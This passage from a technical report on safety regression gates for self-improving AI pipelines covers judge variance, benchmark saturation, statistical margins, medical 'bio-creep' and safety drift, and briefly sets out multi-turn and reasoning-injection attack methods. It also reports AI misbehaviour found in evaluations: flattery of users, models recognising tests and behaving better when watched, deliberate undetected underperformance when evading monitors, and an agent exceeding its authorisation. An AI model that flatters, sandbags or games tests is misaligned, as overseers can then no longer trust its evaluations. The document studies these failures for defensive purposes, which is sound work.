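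According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's release process had four kinds of checks:

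- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Their results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. They also included questions about suicide and health.
- Experts spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify flattery.
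- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. They seemed to like the new one.

OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but no test in the release process tracked flattery. The testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

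The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had also encouraged. A more flattering model could score higher on both the reward and the A/B test. A self-improvement pipeline has the same weakness if one judge model selects the training answers and also scores the gate's tests.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding flattery tests to its release process. It also made problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or a tester's impression. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates with their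 known limitations.

### How much depends on the judge

A benchmark consists of prompts and a method for scoring the answers, and the scoring method can affect the result more than the prompts do. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave the prompts from five benchmarks to 13 open-weight models. They collected one answer per prompt from each model and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods.

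The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method labelled 97% of answers to its prompts unsafe. Another benchmark's method, which counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives specific harmful details, labelled only 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, even a careful explanation of why the request is harmful.

In the study, the typical standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The scoring method had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive.

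Even when the same judge scores both versions, it can put them in the wrong order. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models by safety, one model fine-tuned for finance moved across 9 positions depending on the benchmark and scorer. The three models with the least stable ranks had all received further training for a specialized field. A candidate in a self-improvement pipeline is also a fine-tuned model, and it is often close in safety to the incumbent, so a single judge may be unreliable for comparing the two.

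Agreement also varied by type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, with correlations of about 0.84 and 0.85, but the correlation was 0.29 for privacy and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. A second scoring method or human readers are therefore needed more in a gate that tests privacy than in one that tests fraud.

Even results on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because papers can grade answers differently. *Your Agent May Misevolve* used HarmBench's own classifier. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a loop that attacks a model and retrains it to resist, used GPT-4o to grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. An answer graded 4 counted as a failed attack, even though by the paper's definition it includes explicitly prohibited content. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a different five-point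 scale and counted a 4 as unsafe.

A judge can also change while keeping the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while the July versions remained in use in some products. If a gate's settings specify only "GPT-5.6 Sol", its judge might change between rounds.

Keeping one judge version for every comparison avoids this, but a fixed judge can become less accurate as the models' answers change. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend checking judges against current answers, including long refusals and answers that only partly comply. In a pipeline, people could grade a small sample of each candidate's answers and replace the judge when its grades differ from theirs too often.

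### Three reasons for a near-perfect score

A test is saturated when versions score so near the limit that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau (2026)* counts a test as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the best anyone has observed. If only the first condition holds, the test has stagnated. For example, a test has stagnated if its attack succeeds against every model about 60% of the time, and the remedy is a safer model. A saturated test needs a different remedy, which depends on why the scores are high.

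Saturation is common and can happen quickly. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)* reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A model may have a near-perfect safety score because it is safe, because the test is too easy, or because the model has learned the test. The score is the same in all three cases, so testers need other evidence.

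To find out whether a test is too easy, testers can make the attacks harder without changing the harms. Zheng and colleagues did this with X-Teaming, in which other AI models plan an attack and adapt it over several turns of conversation. Attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 succeeded between 0% and 3.75% of the time on HarmBench, but between 57% and 85% of the time with X-Teaming. The low HarmBench rates therefore reflect the weakness of the attacks as well as the safety of the models.

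An easy test can also exaggerate the benefit of safety training. Zheng and colleagues trained Ministral, a model with 14 billion parameters, using A3, a method that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. The success rate of attacks on the model fell from 53.5% to 6.5% on HarmBench, but only from 100% to 95.6% on the harder X-Teaming test.

A model can learn a test by training on its prompts or very similar ones. To check for this, testers can write new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on the new prompts, it has probably learned the old ones. In a self-improvement pipeline, a model can learn a test even if nobody copies it into the training data, for example when the model writes similar prompts itself or an agent saves test tasks in its memory.

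### What a clean result can show

Suppose a model answers 400 harmful requests without a failure, as Zheng and colleagues' version of Qwen did on HarmBench. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. At a failure rate of 0.75%, a model that receives a million similar requests would give 7,500 harmful answers. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes the 400 prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, and benchmark prompts are not.

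Comparing two versions takes more prompts. Suppose the incumbent fails on a share *p*₁ of prompts and the candidate on a larger share *p*₂. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of prompts for each version is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

| Incumbent's failure rate | Candidate's failure rate | Prompts per version |
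|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 3% | about 600 |
| 1% | 5% | about 220 |
| 1% | 10% | about 80 |

With 400 prompts per version, a gate would detect a doubling from 1% to 2% less than a third of the time. These figures apply when the two sets of answers are independent. Giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the answers pair by pair can reduce the number of prompts needed.

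Errors by the judge raise the number of prompts needed again. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. At a true failure rate of 1%, it reports 1.89%, and more than half of the flagged answers are false alarms. At a true rate of 2%, it reports 2.78%. The measured difference is smaller and the noise greater, so detecting the rise takes about 3,600 prompts per version, twice as many as with a perfect judge. People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer, only 19 to 28 per thousand, but they would still not see the harmful answers that the judge missed.

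### Whether to keep a saturated test

A saturated test can't rank two safe versions. If one version fails once in 400 prompts and the next fails five times, the later version's measured failure rate is five times as high. But if two equally safe versions had six failures between them, the later one would have at least five of them about one time in nine by chance. A long run of passes may also give a team more confidence than the tests justify.

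But the same test can still catch a large loss. About 80 prompts are enough to detect a rise from 1% to 10%. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the similar point that saturated benchmarks can still work as a coarse filter. For example, the Qwen3-Coder agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen began at 99.4%, which left almost no room to show an improvement, but the benchmark did show the fall to 54.4%.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings also support keeping such tests. Their models included three whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. Two of the three stayed among the four least safe in every combination they ranked, even though the order of the models in the middle changed a lot. Tests that rank similar models differently can still all place a model that has lost most of its refusals among the least safe.

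Running 400 prompts takes little compute compared with a training run, so there is a strong case for keeping a saturated test as long as it serves only as an alarm. A pass means that no large loss of safety occurred on those requests, but it is not evidence that the candidate is as safe as the incumbent.

### Harder tests and their costs

The simplest remedy is to write harder prompts. When OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content became relatively saturated, it replaced them with Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. Because these cases are unusually difficult, the failure rate on them is not the rate ordinary users would see. Such conversations also come from an existing product, which a research pipeline may not have.

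Teams can also get more information from their existing tests, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation (2026)* does for capability tests. For a safety test, this might mean sampling ten answers to each prompt instead of one, or recording the full grade instead of a pass or fail. On the five-point scale that Zheng and colleagues used, a version whose answers moved from grade 1 to grade 4 would show no rise in attack success, but its average grade would rise.

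#### Attacks made for each version

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once a model has learned to resist it, so Zheng and colleagues generate new attacks in each round. Attack programs start from a pool of harmful requests and try to break the current version of the model, and successful attacks become training material. An automated researcher tries several training methods and data mixtures. The gate accepts the candidate with the largest safety gain if it still answers harmless requests and follows instructions. The loop stops when no candidate passes.

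*Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that the Shanghai AI Laboratory built using this loop. Before the loop, the developers moved dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking into separate parts of the network, which they remove before release. The middle column below gives the results after that step and before the loop. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Safin-1 | Before the loop | Safin-1.5 |
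|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| H-CoT, attack success | 82.00 | 64.00 | 14.00 |
| X-Teaming, attack success | 64.78 | – | 32.08 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 88.40 | 95.20 | 86.80 |

HarmBench was already saturated, so it provides almost no information about the loop. Attack success rose from four cases in 400 to five. H-CoT, which inserts false steps into the model's reasoning, shows a large improvement, but the developers also used it to choose among candidates, so the improvement partly reflects selection for that test. On X-Teaming, attack success fell by half. This is better evidence because X-Teaming played no part in training or selection. Without a figure for the middle column, though, we can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of removing dangerous knowledge.

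The improvement came with more over-refusal. The share of harmless requests that the model answered fell by 8.4 points during the loop, and the Safin Team report a lower share for Safin-1.5 than for any of the four frontier models they compared it with. The results cover a single round. Three other models that Zheng and colleagues trained went through two or three accepted rounds, so there is little evidence about what happens after ten. This loop is meant to make a model safer, but nobody has yet shown that its tests would protect a model that is training itself on mathematics or code.

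Attacks made for one version can also bias a comparison. Suppose a gate collects the attacks that beat the incumbent and tries them on the candidate. The incumbent fails on all of them by construction, so a candidate that is equally vulnerable, but to slightly different attacks, will look safer. A fair comparison runs the same attack program against each version for the same amount of time. Saved attacks are a useful addition for checking that old weaknesses have not come back.

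#### Auditing by other models

X-Teaming is also an example of automated auditing, in which other models look for faults. DeepSeek-R1 plans the attacks, and a Qwen model writes and improves the messages. They try up to ten plans for each harmful goal, with up to seven turns of conversation. The method finds weaknesses that single prompts miss and can keep producing new attacks as the tested model improves.

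It takes more computing time than a fixed list of prompts, and a stronger attacker raises the attack success rate even if the tested model hasn't changed. The scoring also makes false alarms more likely. An attack counts as successful if any answer in the sequence earns the top grade, so one mistake by the judge among dozens of answers is enough to cause a false alarm. If the attacker, the judge and the automated researcher come from the same family of models, they may also miss the same problems. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o both judged the answers and guided the choice of training methods.

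#### Hidden test sets

Developers can keep some prompts secret so that they don't enter the training data. But outsiders can't check a secret test for bad prompts or wrong labels, and secrecy is hard to maintain in a pipeline that records its own activity. Filters may also miss leaked prompts that have been reworded. Zheng and colleagues, for example, removed only exact copies of test prompts from their general training data. Even if nobody sees the prompts, a hidden test slowly becomes less informative as developers use it to make pass or fail decisions.

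### Keeping results comparable

Scores on a renewed test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Suppose the incumbent had an attack success rate of 2% on last month's test, and the candidate has 8% on this month's. The candidate may be less safe, or the new test may be harder. If testers run the incumbent on the new test and it scores 9%, the candidate is probably no worse. To compare models over a longer period, they also need to run stored copies of earlier versions on each new test, which takes more computing time with every version they keep.

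Published scores don't provide this record. The GPT-5.6 system card takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of earlier models, and OpenAI warns that these figures may differ from those published at launch.

One compromise is to keep a core of the tests fixed and renew the rest as the model improves. The core is the same in every round, so its scores form a continuous record and can reveal a large loss of safety. Testers use the renewed part only to compare versions tested on it under the same conditions.

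In outline, Zheng and colleagues' gate normally measures safety on 128 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful prompts. Once the attack success rate there is below 5%, the gate measures improvement on 50 H-CoT prompts instead. WildJailbreak remains as a safeguard, and attack success on it may not rise by more than 2 percentage points, which allows at most two extra failures in 128.

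Under the rule, a saturated test still serves to detect regressions, but improvement is measured on a harder test, H-CoT. H-CoT has only 50 attacks. A candidate counts as safer if it resists one more of them, and random variation in the answers could easily produce that difference. The rule also needs another test for measuring improvement once H-CoT saturates.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may do well on a safety test because it has learned that test's prompts. If it has learned to recognise tests in general, new or hidden prompts don't solve the problem, because the model may also behave well on unfamiliar prompts that look like a test.

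System cards from 2026 treat evaluation awareness as a practical concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how a grader will score or reward it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring this unspoken awareness and on suppressing the model's internal representations of it. If behaviour gets worse when testers suppress those representations, the earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

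A perfect result is therefore harder to interpret. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Even after 100 attempts without a violation, however, a true rate of 3% would be plausible. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

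A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In an experiment where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. It did not do this in ordinary use. Deliberate underperformance matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score looks reassuring.

For a gate, the main danger is a candidate that recognises tests more often than the incumbent. Suppose both versions behave perfectly when they recognise a test and misbehave in 4% of other cases. If the incumbent recognises 25% of the tests and the candidate 75%, their measured failure rates are 3% and 1%, so the candidate looks safer although the two behave identically in real use. Even if the candidate misbehaved twice as often as the incumbent in real use, its measured rate would be 2%, still below the incumbent's 3%.

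## How much loss to allow, and compared with which version

A gate needs a limit on how far a candidate's score may fall below an earlier version's. A limit of zero would block almost every candidate. Suppose a suite contains ten safety tests and the candidate is as safe as the incumbent. Chance determines which scores higher on each test, so the candidate would match or beat the incumbent on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts, or more often if ties are common.

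*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a self-revising agent for credit checks. Its gate lets a new version fail up to 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right, because random variation between runs makes a limit of zero impossible to meet.

### The non-inferiority margin

The largest loss that a gate tolerates on a measure is called the non-inferiority margin. The term comes from drug trials that aim to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. If S(*v*) is again the share of situations in which version *v* behaves safely, and *m* is the margin, a candidate *c* is acceptable relative to a reference version *r* if

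S(*c*) ≥ S(*r*) − *m*.

If the reference version refuses 98% of harmful requests and the margin is 1 point, the candidate must refuse at least 97%.

These are true rates, which testers can only estimate. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two ways of handling the uncertainty. A "no detected harm" gate rejects a candidate only if the tests show a loss larger than the margin. A non-inferiority gate accepts a candidate only if the tests show that any loss is smaller than the margin. If *D* is the measured change in score and *e* is its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), the conditions for acceptance at a 5% risk of error are:

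- no detected harm: *D* + 1.645*e* ≥ −*m*
- non-inferiority: *D* − 1.645*e* ≥ −*m*

A small test has a large standard error, which makes the "no detected harm" condition easier to meet and the non-inferiority condition harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the candidate's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The candidate meets the "no detected harm" condition 56% of the time and the non-inferiority condition less than 0.1% of the time.

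They also simulated a candidate that had lost slightly more than the margin on one of 32 tests. The "no detected harm" gate accepted it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority gate accepted it in 2.6%. With a single test, the "no detected harm" gate accepted it in 92.7% of trials. Adding tests made that gate more likely to accept the harmful candidate because it required stronger evidence of harm on each test to avoid false alarms.

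The non-inferiority gate needs a lot of data. If both versions refuse 98% of harmful requests, a gate with a 1-point margin needs about 2,400 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of accepting the candidate, and one with a 2-point margin needs about 600. The candidate also has to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. When Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run for lack of data, even when the new models were more accurate on average.

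The margin should depend on how much harm is tolerable. If a model receives a million harmful requests, widening the margin by one percentage point so that a candidate passes allows 10,000 more harmful answers. The number of test prompts should then depend on the margin.

### Twenty small losses

A small margin gives little protection if each candidate is compared only with the version it would replace. Suppose the first version refuses 98% of harmful requests and each update may lose up to 1 percentage point against its predecessor. After 20 accepted updates, the refusal rate can fall to 78%, which means the model answers 22% of harmful requests, up from 2%.

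This is the worst case, but real training can come close to it. The models that Liu and colleagues trained lost 15 to 20 points in their first 200 steps. If the decline was roughly even, a gate that ran every 10 steps would have measured a loss of 1 point or less each time.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a framework for comparing acceptance rules, proves that such losses can add up even when measurement is perfect and every update raises the average score. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate for agents that revise their own harness. The gate limits the share of accepted updates that lose more than the margin against the incumbent, but smaller losses can still add up. In practice they hardly did, and the largest fall below an earlier score averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for a gate that accepted any update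 with a higher score. However, the loop was trying to raise these scores, which were for question answering and programming. A loop that trains for something else doesn't put the same upward pressure on safety scores.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical statisticians met this problem earlier and call it "bio-creep". If regulators require only that each new drug be not much worse than the latest approved one, the standard of treatment can gradually fall. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then release updates without further review. The paper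 models what such a procedure might let through if a manufacturer could propose any update, including a harmful one.

They represent acceptable updates as a graph. Each model is a point, and an arrow from model *f* to model *g* means that *g* may replace *f*. If *M*ₖ is a model's score on measure *k* and *m*ₖ is the margin for that measure, the arrow exists when

*M*ₖ(*g*) ≥ *M*ₖ(*f*) − *m*ₖ for every measure *k*, and *M*ₖ(*g*) > *M*ₖ(*f*) for at least one.

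No measure may get worse by more than its margin, and at least one must improve. For a diagnostic test, the measures are sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative).

A chain of acceptable updates can lead to an unacceptable model. For example, suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the margin is 5 points. An update to 77.5% sensitivity and 81.25% specificity is acceptable, because specificity improves and sensitivity falls by less than the margin. A second update, to 78.75% on both measures, is also acceptable, because sensitivity improves and specificity falls by less than the margin. But the final model is worse than the original on both measures, so updating directly from the original to it would not be acceptable.

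Feng and colleagues simulated one manufacturer that proposed 200 updates of this form, and another whose proposals improved for 15 steps and then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. They compared two error-controlled policies with two simple ones, one that tests each proposal against the first version and one that tests it against the latest approved version. The table gives the final model's average sensitivity over 50 repetitions, in percent. Specificity was within half a point of sensitivity.

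| Policy | Gradual decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 |

When the decline was gradual, comparing each proposal with the latest approved version allowed a loss of about 7 points after roughly nine updates. Comparing with the first version prevented this but did badly when the proposals alternated. Once the models had improved, almost any proposal was better than the first version, so the policy approved proposals that undid the gains.

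The error-controlled policies did well in both cases because they test each proposal against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a given period, using error budgets that a later section explains. When every proposal was a large improvement, however, they took longer than the simple policies to reach the same final accuracy.

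These results assume that the patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population in which the better of two models kept changing. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals then ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for never updating. They concluded that their error-controlled policies can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a possible solution in which experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handles quick updates in between.

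*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses changing populations. Its method runs several approval policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those whose models have recently made fewer errors. It also lets the software abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. If the population changes only by a limited amount at each step, the average error stays below the abstention penalty plus a margin. This limit doesn't depend on any earlier version, so it can't loosen over time. However, it covers only the average over the whole period, and the margin in the simulations was wide, at 60% of the abstention penalty.

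Feng tested the method by predicting hospital deaths from ten years of intensive-care records. The error of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the method kept the average error at about 0.08. An unchanged language model can also become less safe in use, as attackers find new ways around its training.

### Four reference versions

Most published regression gates compare a candidate with the incumbent. This shows what the latest update changed, and both versions are available to test on the same prompts. However, it doesn't measure the total loss over successive updates.

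Comparing each candidate with a fixed original stops losses from adding up over many rounds. Hamm and Zhang simulated loops of 300 decisions in which improving some task categories strongly hurt others. When the allowed loss was 5 points against the incumbent, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20–58% of runs. When it was 5 points against the original, this happened in under 1% of runs. But a candidate compared only with the original may still lose everything that earlier rounds gained. In up to 66% of the runs that used the original, some category fell more than 20 points below its best score.

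Comparing each category with its best past score reduced that figure to at most 2%. But the best measured score is partly luck. Suppose 20 versions all truly refuse 98% of harmful requests, and testers give each of them 400 new prompts. The versions will fail 8 times on average, but the best will probably fail at most 3 times. If the allowed loss is 1 percentage point (4 prompts), a candidate can then fail at most 7 times, so one that is just as safe as the others will be rejected more than half the time. Retesting a stored copy of the best version on the same prompts as the candidate removes this bias.

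An absolute floor, such as a refusal rate of at least 95%, doesn't require comparison with an earlier version. If a new attack succeeds equally often against the original, the incumbent and the candidate, relative comparisons show no loss even when all three are unsafe, but a floor catches the problem. Rejecting the candidate doesn't fix it, because the incumbent also fails and needs repair. A floor also permits any loss that leaves the model above it, and a floor set for one test is meaningless on a harder one.

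These references work better together. A combined rule might require a candidate to refuse

1. at most 1 point less than the incumbent,
2. at most 2 points less than the best accepted version, counting the original, and
3. at least 95% on a fixed set of tests.

In the example above, the refusal rate falls from 98% to 97% and then 96%, and the rule rejects the next candidate, at 95%. The total loss is 2 points instead of 20. If earlier rounds had first raised the rate to 99.5%, the rule would accept 98.5% and 97.5% but reject 96.5%. A check against the original alone would have accepted all three. The incumbent check catches a sudden loss of 1.5 points that the other two checks would allow. The floor limits further loss if the team later names a new original and clears its records, since each reset would otherwise permit another 2 points of loss.

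The example treats the refusal rates as known. With real tests, Hamm and Zhang prove that the loss is at most the margin plus twice the largest measurement error, and keeping that error small takes thousands of prompts per category. The rule can also stall the pipeline. After two losses of 1 point, it rejects every candidate with a further loss until one regains some of the lost safety.

Hamm and Zhang measured how much improvement is lost to per-category checks in a loop where a small Qwen model rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. The average score rose by 44 points when the gate accepted any prompt with a higher average. It rose by 37 points when they checked each category against its original score, and by 34 when they checked each against its best score so far. Some category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of the 30 runs without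 these checks, and in none of the 30 runs with them. All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt. In a self-training pipeline, a temporary loss of safety matters more, because the affected version also generates the training data for the next round.

*Safin-1.5* uses different reference models for different measures. Its gate compares a candidate's instruction following and answers to harmless requests with those of the initial model, so that small losses can't accumulate. But once few attacks from the original pool of safety data succeed, the gate lets a candidate do slightly worse on that pool than the current model. These losses could add up over several rounds, until the attack success rate on that pool is no longer low and the gate again requires an improvement.

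### An average can hide failures

All of these rules compare rates over a whole test, and a rate can stay the same while the model starts to fail on particular requests. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address this during fine-tuning. For each harmful request *x* in a safety dataset with a safe answer *y*, they define the loss as

Δ = log P_old(*y* | *x*) − log P_new(*y* | *x*),

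where P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give to the safe answer. A loss of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less probable. Suppose 8 of 100 requests have a loss of 1, which cuts the probability of the safe answer by almost two thirds, and the other 92 are unchanged. The average loss is only 0.08, so a limit of 0.1 on the average would allow it.

Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of requests with a large loss:

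share of requests with Δ > *t* ≤ *a*.

This is called a chance constraint. They set *t* to 0.1 and *a* to 5%, so the model in the example would fail at 8%. Training can't smoothly follow a count, because counts change in jumps, so they replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the count. They then adjust each training step just enough to stay within the limit.

The constraint was tested on data in which half the examples were harmful, which is far harsher than ordinary self-training. After training on a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 34.0% of harmful prompts with the constraint and 54.6% without it, compared with 35.0% before training. The constraint preserves the old level of safety, even when that level is poor. It controlled the worst cases less well than the average. On a model with 9 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers hardly changed,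 but the 90th-percentile harm score rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. One possible reason is that the constraint applies to the probability of recorded answers, while the harm scores came from new answers to new prompts.

A gate can apply the same idea by counting the prompts that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks, for agents that edit their own instructions. A gate that used only the average score accepted edits that broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already solve. The *SAGE* gate counts the newly solved tasks *w* and the newly broken tasks *b*, and requires *w* − λ*b* > 0, where λ is at least 1 and larger values give broken tasks more weight. It also caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break and tests whether the gain could be due to chance. The edits it accepted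 broke fewer tasks in 19 of 20 settings and led to the highest final score in all 20.

Suppose the incumbent refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests in a safety test and the candidate refuses 182. The candidate scores 1 percentage point higher, but it may have gained 12 refusals and lost 10. If each lost refusal counts double (λ = 2), the result is 12 − 20 = −8, and the gate rejects the candidate. Those 10 lost refusals could still be due to chance. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing each prompt and is tested twice on the same 200 prompts, it will on average answer 9 or 10 in the second run that it refused in the first. Testing the incumbent twice shows how many refusals to expect to lose by chance.

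The total also counts all harmful requests equally. A newly answered question about making a nerve agent matters more than a newly written insult, so developers might set a much lower limit for the most dangerous requests and have people read each response that changes.

### Trading safety for capability

A margin lets a candidate score slightly lower on safety because the tests are noisy. Whether to accept a real loss of safety in return for a more capable model is a separate decision.

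One argument for allowing some loss of safety is that refusing too much also does harm. Under the acceptability graph used in medicine, sensitivity can fall slightly if specificity improves, because false alarms hurt patients too. A strict limit can also make a model less accurate. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments on school mathematics, the smallest model reached 63% accuracy without the constraint and 27% with it. If a safer model is much less useful, people may switch to a less safe one, and the limit won't protect them.

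The argument against trading safety for capability is that the people who gain are often not the people who are harmed. The victim of a cyberattack does not benefit from the better code that an update gives someone else. A capability gain can also make each remaining failure more dangerous, because the model's harmful answers become more competent. And since a self-improvement pipeline offers a new capability gain in every round, a gate that accepts 1 point less safety for 3 points more in mathematics can allow that trade every time.

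Reducing refusals of harmless requests is easier to justify, because it need not make the model less safe. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a loop that revised the safety prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its gate accepted a clause that cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%. It rejected two clauses that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. Those rates would match one, two and three unsafe cases out of 90, so the differences may be due to chance and the rejected clauses may have been no worse than the accepted one.

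The best reason not to let an automatic gate trade safety for capability is the danger of repeated trades. The gate can instead treat safety on harmful requests as a fixed limit and choose the most capable candidate within it. Entesari and Fazlyab frame the problem the same way. People can still decide to accept a safety loss for a particular gain, such as a much better medical model, but under the combined rule above, that loss should count towards the same 2 points as any other.

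## Slow drift and sudden breaks

Drift is a loss of safety that builds up over many rounds, with each round's loss too small to stand out. A break is a large loss within one round or a few training steps. When a gate catches a break, it rejects the candidate, and the incumbent is unaffected. By the time anyone notices drift, the incumbent has lost safety too, and the developers have to go back to an older version.

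### The same decline can be either

Whether a loss stands out depends on the noise in the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this noise by asking an unchanged model the same questions twice. The two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan then calculated the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This threshold was about 3 to 11 points for questions on whether a model would seek extra resources or access for itself. For a set of 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a loss of 10 points in one round would usually be mistaken for chance variation.

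Suppose a model's refusal rate falls steadily from 98% to 78% over 200 training steps, about as fast as the steepest early declines that Liu and colleagues measured. With 400 prompts per test, one comparison would reliably detect a loss of at least about 3 points at the start and 8 at the end, because results vary more as the rate moves away from 100%. A gate that runs every 10 steps compares versions that differ by 1 point and will probably detect nothing. A gate that runs every 100 steps finds two losses of 10 points. Whether this decline counts as drift or a break therefore depends on how often the gate runs.

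The gate could keep running frequently and still find the same 10-point loss by also comparing each candidate with the version from 100 steps earlier. A larger test would help too, because 40,000 prompts would be enough to detect each 1-point loss on its own.

### Why safety might fail suddenly

Some safety losses happen too fast for any practical testing schedule to catch them as a series of small declines. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which training on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five steps. They offer a theory of why harmless training might leave safety intact at first and then damage it quickly.

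The theory treats a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the point, and some directions of movement affect safe answers far more than others. Springer and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to a small movement in each direction. They assume three conditions:

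1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions account for nearly all of the effect on safe answers.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first training step is almost perpendicular to those directions, so it does little damage.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The direction of training changes as the weights move, and it turns towards the sensitive directions.

Similarly, if a car sets off parallel to a cliff edge on a road that curves towards the edge, its initial heading doesn't show the danger.

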